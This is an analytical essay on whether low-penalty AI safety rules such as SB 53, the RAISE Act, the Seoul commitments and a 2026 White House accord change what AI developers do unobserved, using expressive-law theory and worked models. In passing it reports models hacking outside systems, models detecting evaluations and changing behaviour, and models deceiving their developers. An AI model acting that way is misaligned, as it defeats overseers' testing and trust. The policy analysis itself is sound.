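# Whether norm-signalling safety rules change what AI developers do when no one is watching

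## What does the question ask, and what would count as an answer?

Norm-signalling safety rules are laws, pledges and codes of conduct that set out what responsible organisations do but carry little or no penalty for breaking them. Many of the rules for developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are of this kind. Between July 2023 and September 2026, leading developers signed pledges at the White House, at a summit in Seoul and then at the White House again. They also published their own safety policies and came under a Californian law whose largest fine equals about 15 minutes of revenue for the biggest of them.

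Whether norm-signalling safety rules achieve anything depends largely on what developers do when outsiders cannot see them. A company can publish a safety policy, report its test results and use the rule's language with journalists, yet still run its laboratory as it did before. For a while at least, it will look the same from outside as a company that follows the rule even where no regulator, customer or reporter would notice a lapse.

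### Definitions

A rule is norm-signalling when its expected penalty is too small to deter, so that it must work mainly by stating what others expect. Deterrence means obeying because the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, outweighs the gain from breaking the rule. A fine F deters a company that stands to gain G only if p × F > G, where p is the chance of getting caught. The expressive effect of a rule is the change in conduct caused by the shared expectation it makes public, rather than by its penalty. Unobserved conduct is what a company or person does where regulators, customers and the public cannot see it at the time.

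Suppose a town requires dog owners to clean up after their dogs in the park. The fine is £20 and the only warden catches one lapse in 500, so the expected fine is 4 pence, and hardly anyone would clean up just to avoid that. Some owners may still start to clean up because they learn from the bylaw that their neighbours mind. If an owner starts doing so even on winter nights, when the park is empty, because of what the bylaw revealed about the neighbours, the bylaw has had an expressive effect on unobserved conduct. An owner who starts cleaning up only on Sunday mornings, when the neighbours are there to disapprove, has changed little beyond what the neighbours see.

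Unlike dog owners, companies leave records. They therefore face later exposure, the chance that an incident, a leak, a lawsuit or an audit will reveal conduct that nobody outside can see today. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes how six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A developer that fears such a story may follow a rule in private without caring about the rule. Its motive resembles deterrence, except that the penalty comes from newspapers, customers and courts, and hardly at all from the statute's fine. Better private conduct therefore does not by itself prove an expressive effect.

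### The rules at issue

In July 2023 leading companies pledged to manage the risks of their AI systems in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which is kept in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards each one triggers. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, four more companies had joined by December 2025 and twelve had published a framework. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, but only eight include conditions for halting development.

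California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, made the previously voluntary framework a legal duty. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it, but the developer chooses the content. Legislators also removed much of what would have made the bill enforceable before passing it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed the requirement to publicly disclose risk assessments of internally used models.

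Like California, New York cut the maximum fines in its AI safety law tenfold before the law took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That version capped the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, down from $10 million, and the penalty for later ones at $3 million, down from $30 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

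The European Union's AI Act differs from these because its fines grow with the size of the company. Providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree, for instance, to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

President Trump called the newest of the rules, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times noted in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Signatories agree to engage an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

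| Rule | Whom it binds | Penalty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Companies that signed, seven at first | None | No appointed body |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Sixteen companies, later twenty | None | No appointed body |
| Company frontier safety frameworks (from September 2023) | The company that wrote the framework | None, unless a law adds one | The company, in some cases with its board or outside evaluators |
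| California SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Up to $1 million per violation, for the companies above $500 million | The Attorney General, who alone can sue; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same group as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General |
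| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; the Code binds only signatories | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover | The European Commission |
| White House accord (September 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | None | The company's own team, an auditor it engages and a committee of its board |

### How small the penalties are

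A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $76,000 a minute, so it earns $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, in about 13 minutes. It would earn the $10 million in the earlier draft in a little over two hours. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum fine equals about seventeen and a half hours of revenue, which is more noticeable but still only 0.2% of its annual revenue.

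Revenue is only a rough yardstick, since deterrence depends on what a company gains by breaking the rule. If skipping a safety test let the $40 billion company release a model a week early, and this added 1% to that week's revenue, the company would gain about $7.7 million. Even if the Attorney General were certain to find out and win the maximum fine of $1 million, the fine would be far smaller than the gain. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine drops to $100,000. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher also argues that the $1 million fine does little to deter, comparing it with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. The arithmetic does not depend on her politics, though she writes from the standpoint of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter rules.

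The total fine could exceed $1 million, because that limit applies to each violation and the statute does not define how to count violations. The Attorney General might try to treat a long lapse as many violations, but would need 400 at the maximum fine to reach 1% of the larger company's yearly revenue.

SB 53 is even weaker for smaller firms. A developer that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish a basic transparency report, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's own penalty clause covers only large developers, so for smaller ones these duties are close to pure norm-signalling.

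European fines can be much larger. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover. For the example company, with $40 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, which is eleven days of revenue and 1,200 times the Californian maximum. A 1% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $12 million, more than the company gains from the early release. If a company behaves better in private because of the AI Act, fear of the fine is enough to explain the change, so its behaviour is little evidence about norms.

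Some specialists would object to treating SB 53 as a signal at all. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a way of producing evidence. On this account, companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons for them, public bodies gain the means to verify the companies' claims, and the small fine matters less than the flow of information. The objection has force, because a law that produces records also raises the chance of later exposure. But SB 53 as enacted provides little verification so far. It relies mainly on reports that companies write about themselves, and Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Two further Californian laws, signed in September 2026, regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one (Mondaq, *California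 Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).

The description of SB 53 as mainly a signal fits the largest firms in 2026 but could soon become outdated. Illinois will add independent audits at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help New York's regulator review the frameworks that companies submit. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California published recommendations for further legislation a day later, including ongoing oversight requirements for developers.

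### What outsiders can and cannot see

Outsiders can read the framework, the reports that accompany a new model, and the justification that SB 53 requires within 30 days of any material change to the framework. They can also test the released model themselves. These materials are enough to start a dispute. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public dispute under SB 53, in which the Midas Project based its accusation largely on documents that OpenAI had published.

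Much of what the frameworks promise concerns activity outside public view, including internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models inside the company. Internal deployment often starts before a public release and may never lead to one. SB 53 requires a public report when a company makes a model available to a third party, so a model that stays in-house does not trigger one. Large developers must instead send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries give the state the company's own account of its conduct, but the office must limit access to staff who need them, and the public cannot obtain them under California's records law.

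Test conditions are also hard to observe. Readers cannot tell from a published score how hard the testers tried to bring out a dangerous ability, which version of the model they used or how many attempts they left out. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and that full access to their internals does not solve the problem. A developer can therefore run every promised test in good faith and still misjudge what its model does in ordinary use.

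Security is similar. Eleven of the twelve frameworks promise to protect model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model. Outsiders usually learn that the protection was poor only after someone has broken through it. If a developer skips a step, outsiders may see no sign of it, since a model that missed a test looks the same to its users as one that passed.

Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, holds that accountability requires observable conduct, a body that can demand an explanation, and the power to impose consequences. If conduct can't be observed, no one can demand an explanation for it or impose consequences. He classes AI companies' voluntary commitments as self-governance and considers them the weakest institutional design among his six cases, though he stresses that these are one analyst's judgements.

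Information that outsiders can't see now can also become visible to them later. SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but the company must keep the full versions for five years. A manager who signs such a document knows that an investigator may later read the redacted parts.

### The comparison that would answer the question

To measure how a rule affects unobserved conduct, a researcher would need to know how often companies did what the rule requires when watched and when unwatched, both before and after the rule. With invented figures, those four rates might look like this.

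| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance when watched | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Compliance when unwatched | 35% | 40% | +5 points |
| Observation gap | 15 points | 40 points | +25 points |

The effect on unobserved conduct is 5 points. A study of only published documents and released models would correctly find an effect of 30 points on observed conduct. If four-fifths of the relevant conduct is unobserved, the overall improvement is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5, or 10 points, a third of the effect on observed conduct.

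The test of a rule's effect in private is the change in unwatched compliance, not the size of the observation gap, which is the difference between watched and unwatched compliance. In the example, the gap grows from 15 points to 40 even though unwatched compliance improves, because watched compliance improves faster. A wide gap after a rule takes effect therefore does not prove that the rule failed in private.

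Even that change may have other causes, because AI developers faced many pressures at once in 2026. New capabilities, security incidents or customer demands could each have raised hidden compliance without a statute. Researchers usually address this problem with a comparison group. If compliance rose 5 points at companies covered by the rule, but also rose from 35% to 38% at companies outside it, only 2 of the 5 points can be attributed to the rule. Such groups are scarce in this industry, because SB 53 applies to all the largest American developers at once and companies choose for themselves whether to sign a pledge. According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting in September 2026 without signing the accord, but a later difference between Microsoft and the six signatories might reflect whatever led them to make different choices about signing.

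The standard of comparison also has to stay the same. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but allows the company to amend it. A developer that promised ten tests and ran seven has a compliance rate of 70%. If it cuts the promise to seven tests and still runs seven, the rate rises to 100% even though its testing has not changed. A fair comparison therefore has to count the tests, controls and delays themselves against a fixed list, rather than use the company's own measure of its success.

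A developer could also, in principle, keep a risky model in internal use for longer, because the public duties in SB 53 begin when a model reaches outside users. Compliance among released models would then rise partly because the risky model was not among them.

Even if unwatched compliance rose because of the rule, the reason would remain open, since fear of later exposure and the expressive effect of the rule, meaning the influence of the norm it signals, predict the same improvement. Comparing decisions that are easy to trace with those that are hard to trace could help separate the two explanations. A decision that passes through emails, test logs and twenty colleagues may surface in a lawsuit, but a tester's choice about whether to spend another afternoon looking for a flaw almost certainly never will. If a rule improves only the traceable decisions, fear of exposure is the better explanation.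 Improvement in both kinds would point towards the norm itself.

### Ways of seeing hidden conduct afterwards

No one has the four numbers for AI developers. Researchers have to rely on partial evidence, most of it gathered after the event, and each source is biased in a different way.

Covert tests come closest to the ideal. A researcher poses as an ordinary customer, or sets up a website to see which automated visitors ignore its instructions, and the company does not know that anyone is measuring. These tests can sample ordinary conduct instead of scandals, but they show only what is visible from outside the company. A researcher posing as a customer can find out how a chatbot treats a dangerous request, but not whether the developer skipped an internal review. Firms that learn to recognise the testers will also look better than they are.

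Server logs automatically record who requested what from a website, so they include compliant visits as well as violations, and nobody compiles them to support a conclusion. But they rely on visitors to identify themselves. A program that poses as a human reader may not show up as a program, so counts of violations tend to miss the most deliberate evasion.

Court documents can show what happens inside a company, because a judge can compel it to hand over emails and make its managers testify under oath. But they exist only where someone had a grievance, the money to sue and a case that did not settle early. Lawyers then select the passages that help their side. The documents can therefore describe one decision accurately but mislead readers about the many others that no one litigated.

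Insiders see things that no document records, such as a meeting where someone decided to skip a step, but those who speak are not a random sample of staff. Some have quarrelled with their employer, and many who stay have shares, friendships and careers that give them reasons to keep quiet. The law also affects who speaks. SB 53's new protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

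Incident reports are the source most likely to grow, since California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it and New York will require it within 72 hours. California's narrow definition mostly covers events in which someone died or was injured or a catastrophic risk came about, plus cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater danger. A company that ignored its own framework has no incident to report if no such event followed. A developer with good monitoring will also find more incidents than a careless one, and may look worse as a result.

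All of these sources except covert tests and logs share a bias that matters more than their individual faults, which is that they reveal failures far more often than quiet compliance. People have little reason to leak a memo showing that a test took place on schedule. A company might follow the rule on 800 of 1,000 hidden occasions and break it on the other 200. If one lapse in ten and one act of compliance in a hundred came to light, the public would learn of 20 lapses and 8 acts of compliance. Lapses would then make up 71% of the visible record, even though the company broke the rule only 20% of the time.

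The bias also distorts comparisons over time, because a safety rule may change the share of lapses that become known. Suppose that a new law cuts lapses from 200 to 150, and its reporting duties raise the share that become known from 10% to 20%. Known lapses rise from 20 to 30 while actual lapses fall by a quarter, and a newspaper that counted scandals would conclude that the law had made things worse. Low counts can mislead too. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised, aggregated annual reports on critical safety incidents. A low count in those reports could mean that developers had few serious incidents, that most failures fell outside the definition, or that companies had not noticed their failures.

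## Why might a weakly enforced rule change conduct, or change only the explanation?

In the usual economic account, laws change behaviour by penalising some actions, so a weakly enforced rule should have little effect. Several legal scholars and economists think a rule can also change behaviour by informing people about each other, about a danger, or about how others will interpret an act. Their theories make different predictions about conduct that nobody can see.

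### Routes from a signal to hidden conduct

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) imagines a place with no custom about which side of the road to drive on. If the government announces "Drive on the right" and attaches no penalty, people will probably obey, because each driver expects the others to keep right and wants to avoid a crash. The announcement creates a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to expect each other to choose it. According to *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, which tests the theory, the effect depends on neither the law's legitimacy nor sanctions.

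Drivers keep right on roads without police because driving on the left would risk a collision. When a rule coordinates people, they should follow it even unobserved if a mismatch would hurt whoever causes it. Some AI safety practices work this way. For example, two developers that want to warn each other about dangerous capabilities gain from using the same severity scale, and neither would gain by secretly using a different one.

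Safety testing fits less well, because a developer may gain by skipping a test that its rival runs. Suppose two developers each decide privately whether to run a costly test. The invented payoffs below show how well one developer does given its rival's choice.

| The developer's choice | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 3 | 0 |
| Skip, when releasing first brings a small gain | 2 | 1 |
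| Skip, when releasing first brings a large gain | 4 | 1 |

If the developer thinks its rival will test with probability q, testing is worth 3q on average. When releasing first brings a small gain, skipping is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so testing is the better choice if q is above 0.5. A rule that raised the developer's estimate of q from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore lead it to test even when no one is watching, without any penalty. When releasing first brings a large gain, skipping is worth 1 + 3q, which is more than 3q whatever the value of q. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a cooperation problem, and McAdams accepts that solving one requires a change in the payoffs.

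Even with a small gain, the developer has to guess q, because it can't see its rival's tests. A single leak about a skipped test could push its estimate back below one half. McAdams called his analysis highly preliminary and the supporting experiments indirect, because they did not specifically address law.

McAdams argues in other work, some of it with Dhammika Dharmapala, that legislation can also reveal what lawmakers know about a risk and whether the public approves of an activity. A manager who learns from a law that a model could help someone build a weapon has a reason to test it even when no one is watching, because the danger is the same either way. News that the public disapproves of untested models matters mainly when the public might find out that a model wasn't tested.

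*Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) cites a study of Britain's Covid-19 lockdown by Galbiati and colleagues as evidence that even weakly enforced rules can change beliefs about public attitudes. After the lockdown began, many more survey respondents believed that most other people approved of the measures, and this change in belief accompanied a significant drop in people's movements. But neighbours can see who goes out, so the study is better evidence about beliefs than about private conduct.

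Roy (2025), in *Can Laws Send the Right Message*, doubts that laws often inform people about others' attitudes. People would have to know the law better than they know the behaviour of those around them, and care about the group whose attitudes it represents. A German survey in 2008 found that less than half the population knew of a workplace harassment policy passed two years earlier. Large AI developers employ lawyers and will know about SB 53, but their engineers may care more about what colleagues and people at rival laboratories think than about what Californian voters think.

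The record of laws against customary gifts is mixed. Roy reports that spending on gifts in South Korea fell soon after a 2015 anti-corruption law limited gifts to about $45, although people could still exchange them in private. India's ban on dowries, which dates from the 1960s, has had little effect. The recipient of a gift always knows about it, so neither case involves fully hidden conduct.

Other scholars emphasise what an act means to those who see it. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, begins from the observation that actions carry meanings, as when a lawyer wears a loud tie to court. Nadler (2024), in *Expressive law and social norms*, writes that legislation can change such meanings, and gives discrimination as an example of behaviour that can come to look morally wrong. If releasing an untested model came to look reckless instead of bold, managers might avoid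 doing it in front of colleagues and journalists. If nobody else would find out, the change in meaning should make little difference unless the people involved also came to see the act differently.

A new law can also change conduct by giving people an excuse. Roy recounts Lawrence Lessig's example of duelling in France, where men could refuse a challenge without looking like cowards by citing the law against duels. The law helped because duelling was already unpopular. A safety manager who wants to delay a release could cite SB 53 in the same way, even in a meeting that no outsider attends. On this account, a rule can change both the explanation and the hidden conduct, provided that someone at the company already wants the change.

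People who internalise a norm, meaning they come to hold it as their own, should behave better even in complete privacy. Nadler argues that a law that changes moral attitudes reduces the state's need to enforce it or even to monitor the activity. She adds that people who think they chose an action freely are more likely to bring their attitudes into line with it than people who think the law forced them, which favours weak rules. A developer that writes its own safety framework might therefore grow more attached to it than one that receives a list of orders. But the classic experiment Nadler cites involved people choosing between consumer products, where far less was at stake than in delaying a model worth billions.

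People may also obey because they regard the lawmaker as legitimate. This sense of duty doesn't depend on being watched, so it too predicts compliance when no one is looking. Nadler cites the psychologist Tom Tyler for evidence that legitimacy depends on whether authorities use fair procedures. She also describes a study of United Nations diplomats in New York, who faced no penalties for parking tickets before 2002. Diplomats from countries with very corrupt governments were the most likely to build up unpaid tickets, which suggests that general attitudes to law affect behaviour when there are no penalties. Legitimacy is a stronger reason to obey a statute such as SB 53, which an elected legislature passed, than a framework that a company wrote for itself.

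### A model of cost, penalty and esteem

Bénabou and Tirole combine personal values, penalties and reputation in one model. Each person decides whether to do something that benefits others at a personal cost c. Someone who does it gains a personal satisfaction v, avoids a penalty y and earns a better reputation, to which everyone gives the same weight μ. In a simplified form of the model, a person complies when

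v > c − y − μΔ

Here Δ is the esteem gap, which is the average v that observers attribute to people who comply minus the average v they attribute to people who don't.

Suppose the "people" are AI developers whose values of v are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone above some cutoff v* complies, the average v is (1 + v*)/2 among those who comply and v*/2 among the rest, so Δ is 1/2 for any cutoff. Let c = 0.8, y = 0.05 and μ = 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real developers.

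When others are watching, the fine lowers the cutoff from 0.8 by 0.05 and esteem lowers it by another 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). The cutoff is then 0.45, so 55% of developers comply. When nobody can see, neither applies, so the cutoff is 0.8 and only 20% comply. The fine accounts for 5 points of the difference and esteem for 30.

A chance of later exposure restores part of both motives. If hidden conduct has a 25% chance of coming to light, the cutoff is 0.8 − (0.25 × 0.35), or 0.7125, and about 29% comply. If hidden conduct never comes to light but the rule raises everyone's v by 0.1, values run from 0.1 to 1.1 and 30% of developers are above the cutoff of 0.8, so fear of exposure and a change in values raise hidden compliance by almost the same amount.

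Visible compliance can be just as ambiguous, because a rule might produce it by raising everyone's v by 0.1, or by leaving values unchanged and raising the weight on reputation from 0.6 to 0.8.

| What the rule changes | Compliance when watched | Hidden, with a 25% chance of exposure | Hidden for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 29% | 20% |
| Everyone's v rises by 0.1 | 65% | 39% | 30% |
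| The weight on reputation rises to 0.8 | 65% | 31% | 20% |

Stronger values and greater concern for reputation each raise visible compliance to 65%, so an outsider who looked only at published material would judge the two changes equally successful. But conduct that stays hidden for good improves only if values change. The observation gap, which is the difference between visible compliance and compliance that stays hidden for good, remains at 35 points when values strengthen and widens to 45 when concern for reputation rises.

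Bénabou and Tirole also allow for people who care about their own opinion of themselves and judge their character by what they remember doing. For these people, part of the esteem motive remains when no one is watching. If a third of the original weight on reputation were concern for self-image, 30% of developers would comply in complete secrecy instead of 20%. But a company has no conscience, so any such effect would have to come from its staff.

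The even spread of values keeps the arithmetic simple but leaves out the main argument for symbolic fines in the model. If most people's values are close to the middle of the range, the esteem gap depends on how common compliance is. When nearly everyone complies, the few who refuse look especially bad. A small fine can then start a chain reaction in which a few more people comply, the remaining refusers look worse, and the added stigma leads others to comply.

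Bénabou and Tirole call the size of this chain the social multiplier. In the simplified model it equals 1/(1 + μΔ′), where Δ′ is the rate at which the esteem gap changes as the cutoff rises. If μΔ′ is −0.4, a fine of 0.05 lowers the cutoff by about 0.083. Where compliance is rare and people admire it, μΔ′ may be +0.4, and the same fine lowers the cutoff by only about 0.036. Bénabou and Tirole expect symbolic fines to have large effects where compliance is cheap and easy to observe. Thorough safety testing, by contrast, is expensive and hard to observe.

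When lawmakers know more than the public, people can learn something from the size of a penalty. Bénabou and Tirole show that where most people already comply, a low penalty can be a credible sign of a strong norm, because lawmakers who know the norm is strong have less need for a high penalty. Where people are unsure how much harm an activity does, a high penalty is a sign that the harm is serious.

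The tenfold cuts in maximum fines in California and New York are hard to interpret. Developers could conclude that legislators trusted the industry's norms, that legislators thought the danger was small, or that lobbyists had won. A developer that decided the danger was small would have less reason to test in private.

In the model, if compliance is still rare and admirable, lawmakers cannot use the penalty to fully convey how strong people's values are. They also cannot use it to convey how closely others are watching, because all lawmakers want people to believe they are being watched closely, whether or not they are.

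### Why only the paperwork might change

Organisation scholars call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a formal policy but its daily practice stays the same. This can happen in the worked example. Suppose everyone can see whether a developer has published a safety policy, but nobody can see whether the developer carries it out. Publishing costs 0.1 and carrying the policy out costs 0.8. Avoiding the fine and gaining esteem are together worth 0.35, so every developer publishes a policy, but only 20% carry it out. The other 80% have each responded sensibly to what others can see.

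Once every developer has published a policy, publishing one no longer distinguishes the developers that follow theirs. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that explicit commitments to behave ethically cannot signal ethical intent on their own. They would have to correlate reliably with ethical behaviour, and a company can easily make a commitment without changing much. One remedy is to demand signals that require more of a company, but Rosenstock warns that a company may be unable to provide them and still compete.

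Ambiguous laws make decoupling easier to defend. If a statute requires a framework but leaves its contents to the company, the company's lawyers and safety staff decide what counts as compliance. Regulators and judges may later accept common industry practice as the standard because they have no other. The result can be symbolic compliance, where a company has the policy, committee and senior safety officer expected of a careful developer, whether or not they affect its decisions.

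Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use model evaluations, open-source releases and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. One of their examples is Anthropic's response to SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, in which the company said the immaturity of AI evaluation was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too soon.

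Yew and Judge do not claim the techniques are necessarily ineffective. A company can run a useful test and also cite it as a reason against stricter laws. Their analysis is therefore better evidence about how companies influence rules than about what companies do in private.

People also learn from rules which reasons to give. New employees at an AI company might soon learn to write "our assessment found no material increase in risk" rather than "we had to release before our competitor did", even when the decision is the same. On this view, the motives people state are partly a vocabulary they learn from their audience, so new reasons are poor evidence of new motives. Yew and Judge make a similar distinction in discussing pretexts, which are arguments that appeal to good values while hiding the true motive. They note that identifying a pretext can depend on knowing someone's intentions, which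 outsiders rarely do.

Decoupling leaves hidden conduct unchanged, but crowding out makes it worse. Crowding out happens when attaching a price or penalty to conduct makes people less willing to do the right thing for its own sake. One possible reason is that people take a penalty as a sign that others are behaving badly.

Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013) in which two players' rewards depended on the lower of their two efforts. Sanctions imposed by the experimenters raised effort. In another version, a third party who had watched an earlier round chose whether to impose the sanctions. When that person imposed them, players who had worked hard took this as a sign that their partner had not, and reduced their own effort.

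In the worked example, suppose developers come to see the fine of 0.05 as a charge for skipping tests, and this lowers everyone's v by 0.1. Without the fine, 50% would comply when watched and 20% when hidden. With it, 45% would comply when watched and 10% when hidden. A fine of 0.15 with the same loss of motivation would raise visible compliance to 55% but leave hidden compliance at 10%. A researcher who measured only visible conduct would conclude that this larger fine had worked, although it had halved hidden compliance.

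Norm-signalling rules are probably less likely than strict ones to suggest that lawmakers expect widespread cheating, because their penalties are small. But developers may be more likely to treat a small penalty as a price for breaking the rule. Bénabou and Tirole also warn that strong penalties for conduct a government can verify may suggest that people are generally selfish, which weakens norms for conduct it cannot verify. For instance, heavy fines for late incident reports could in principle make staff less careful with tests that no inspector will examine.

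### Whether repeated signals lose their force

Weakly enforced rules may lose influence as they are repeated. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi argues that issuing more declarations on AI without more enforcement weakens each one, just as issuing more money without more output reduces what each unit buys. He thinks the warnings about AI are true, unlike the shepherd boy's in the fable, but people stop responding because they learn that nothing follows a warning. Companies keep joining declarations because joining has no downside and refusing looks bad, but they make only minimal changes to what they do. Floridi applies the same argument to companies' own safety policies.

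Floridi approves of soft law (rules without binding force) when it is iterative, meaning that it prepares the way for binding rules, as earlier non-binding frameworks did for the European Union's data protection regulation. He objects to it when it is substitutive, meaning that it takes the place of enforcement. Iterative instruments should have a review or expiry clause, a timetable for a binding successor, specific duties for identifiable actors, and some monitoring or reporting. He classes the statements from the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits as substitutive.

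Within two years, California's SB 53 turned the main promise that companies made in Seoul into a legal duty, which complicates Floridi's verdict on the summit. He accepts that his argument would fail if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. SB 53 is a state law, not an international agreement, and its timing does not prove that the Seoul pledge helped bring it about. Still, the pledge looks more like a step toward binding rules than he allows.

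Floridi's evidence that declarations lose force is indirect. He draws on research on how people respond to repeated warnings, such as tornado warnings, and on the failure of self-regulation in the digital industry, where he advised several of the initiatives. He offers no measurements of how AI developers behave in private after repeated declarations.

Roy similarly concludes that when people see others openly ignoring one law, they expect less compliance with the next and less enforcement of it. According to McAdams, the legal economist Robert Cooter also thought that unenforced official pronouncements could shift behaviour, if officials had a reputation for predicting it correctly. Enforcement may matter for the same reason, since *Expressive Enforcement* attributes much of a law's expressive impact to how it is enforced. If California's Attorney General ignored a clear violation of SB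 53, other developers would learn that the law might not be enforced, which they could not learn from its text.

Norms can take a long time to recover. Bénabou and Tirole describe research by Besley, Jensen and Persson on local taxes in England and Wales, where compliance was about 97% before an unpopular poll tax replaced the property-based system from 1990 to 1993. Evasion rose to about 15% and was still above its old level in 2009, even though property-based taxation had returned. People evaded because they resented the tax, not because there were too many empty declarations, so the case shows how long the damage can last but does not confirm Floridi's explanation of how it begins.

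### How stated reasons can bind later

Even if a company adopts a safety policy only for show, others can later hold the company to it. Floridi concedes that unenforced norms may give campaigners a vocabulary of accountability to use in litigation, though he denies that this amounts to governance. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can judge a company by a sentence that its communications team wrote to reassure readers.

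A public promise also makes exposure more damaging, because the company then looks dishonest as well as careless. Suppose the promise doubles the loss of esteem from an exposed lapse in the worked example, from 0.3 to 0.6. With a 25% chance of exposure, hidden compliance rises from about 29% to 36%. If exposure is impossible, it stays at 20% whatever the company has promised. Stated reasons can therefore constrain a company even if no one there has internalised the norm, but only if lapses might later be exposed.

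Whether a rule changes conduct also depends on how precisely the company commits itself. A promise to test "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run ten named tests before every release, so lawyers who expect others to use the document against the company have good reason to prefer the vaguer wording. Holding companies to their existing promises may therefore improve their conduct but also make their next promises less demanding.

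Stated reasons might still change people, though more slowly. Nadler's account of attitude change suggests that employees who repeatedly give safety as the reason for decisions they regard as their own could come to believe that reason. This is a conjecture, because it extends her argument from actions to explanations, and from individuals to people working under a company's incentives.

### Where the predictions differ

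Posner recalls in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law* that game-theoretic models of social norms seemed able to explain too much. The same danger exists here, because almost any record of a company's behaviour will fit at least one theory. The theories are easier to test where one predicts something that another rules out.

| Explanation | Hidden conduct that may surface later | Conduct that stays hidden for good | Evidence against it |
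|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Improves if developers expect rivals to comply | Same | Developers keep testing after learning that rivals do not |
| Risk information, internalisation or legitimacy | Improves | Improves | Gains appear only in decisions that leave records |
| Concern for reputation | Improves | No change | Gains are equally large in decisions that leave no records |
| Decoupling | No change | No change | Developers spend more time and computing power on hidden tests |
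| Crowding out | Worsens unless fear of exposure outweighs the lost motivation | Worsens | Hidden compliance holds steady or rises after a penalty arrives |
| Loss of credibility | Improves less with each new unenforced rule | Same | Later rules have as much effect as earlier ones |

Evidence about resources is especially useful for testing decoupling. A company can rewrite a policy in an afternoon, but giving safety testers another month with a model means delaying something else or paying for more staff and computers. If frameworks grew longer while testing time stayed the same, decoupling would be the natural explanation. It would be hard to defend if testing time grew even for models the company never meant to release.

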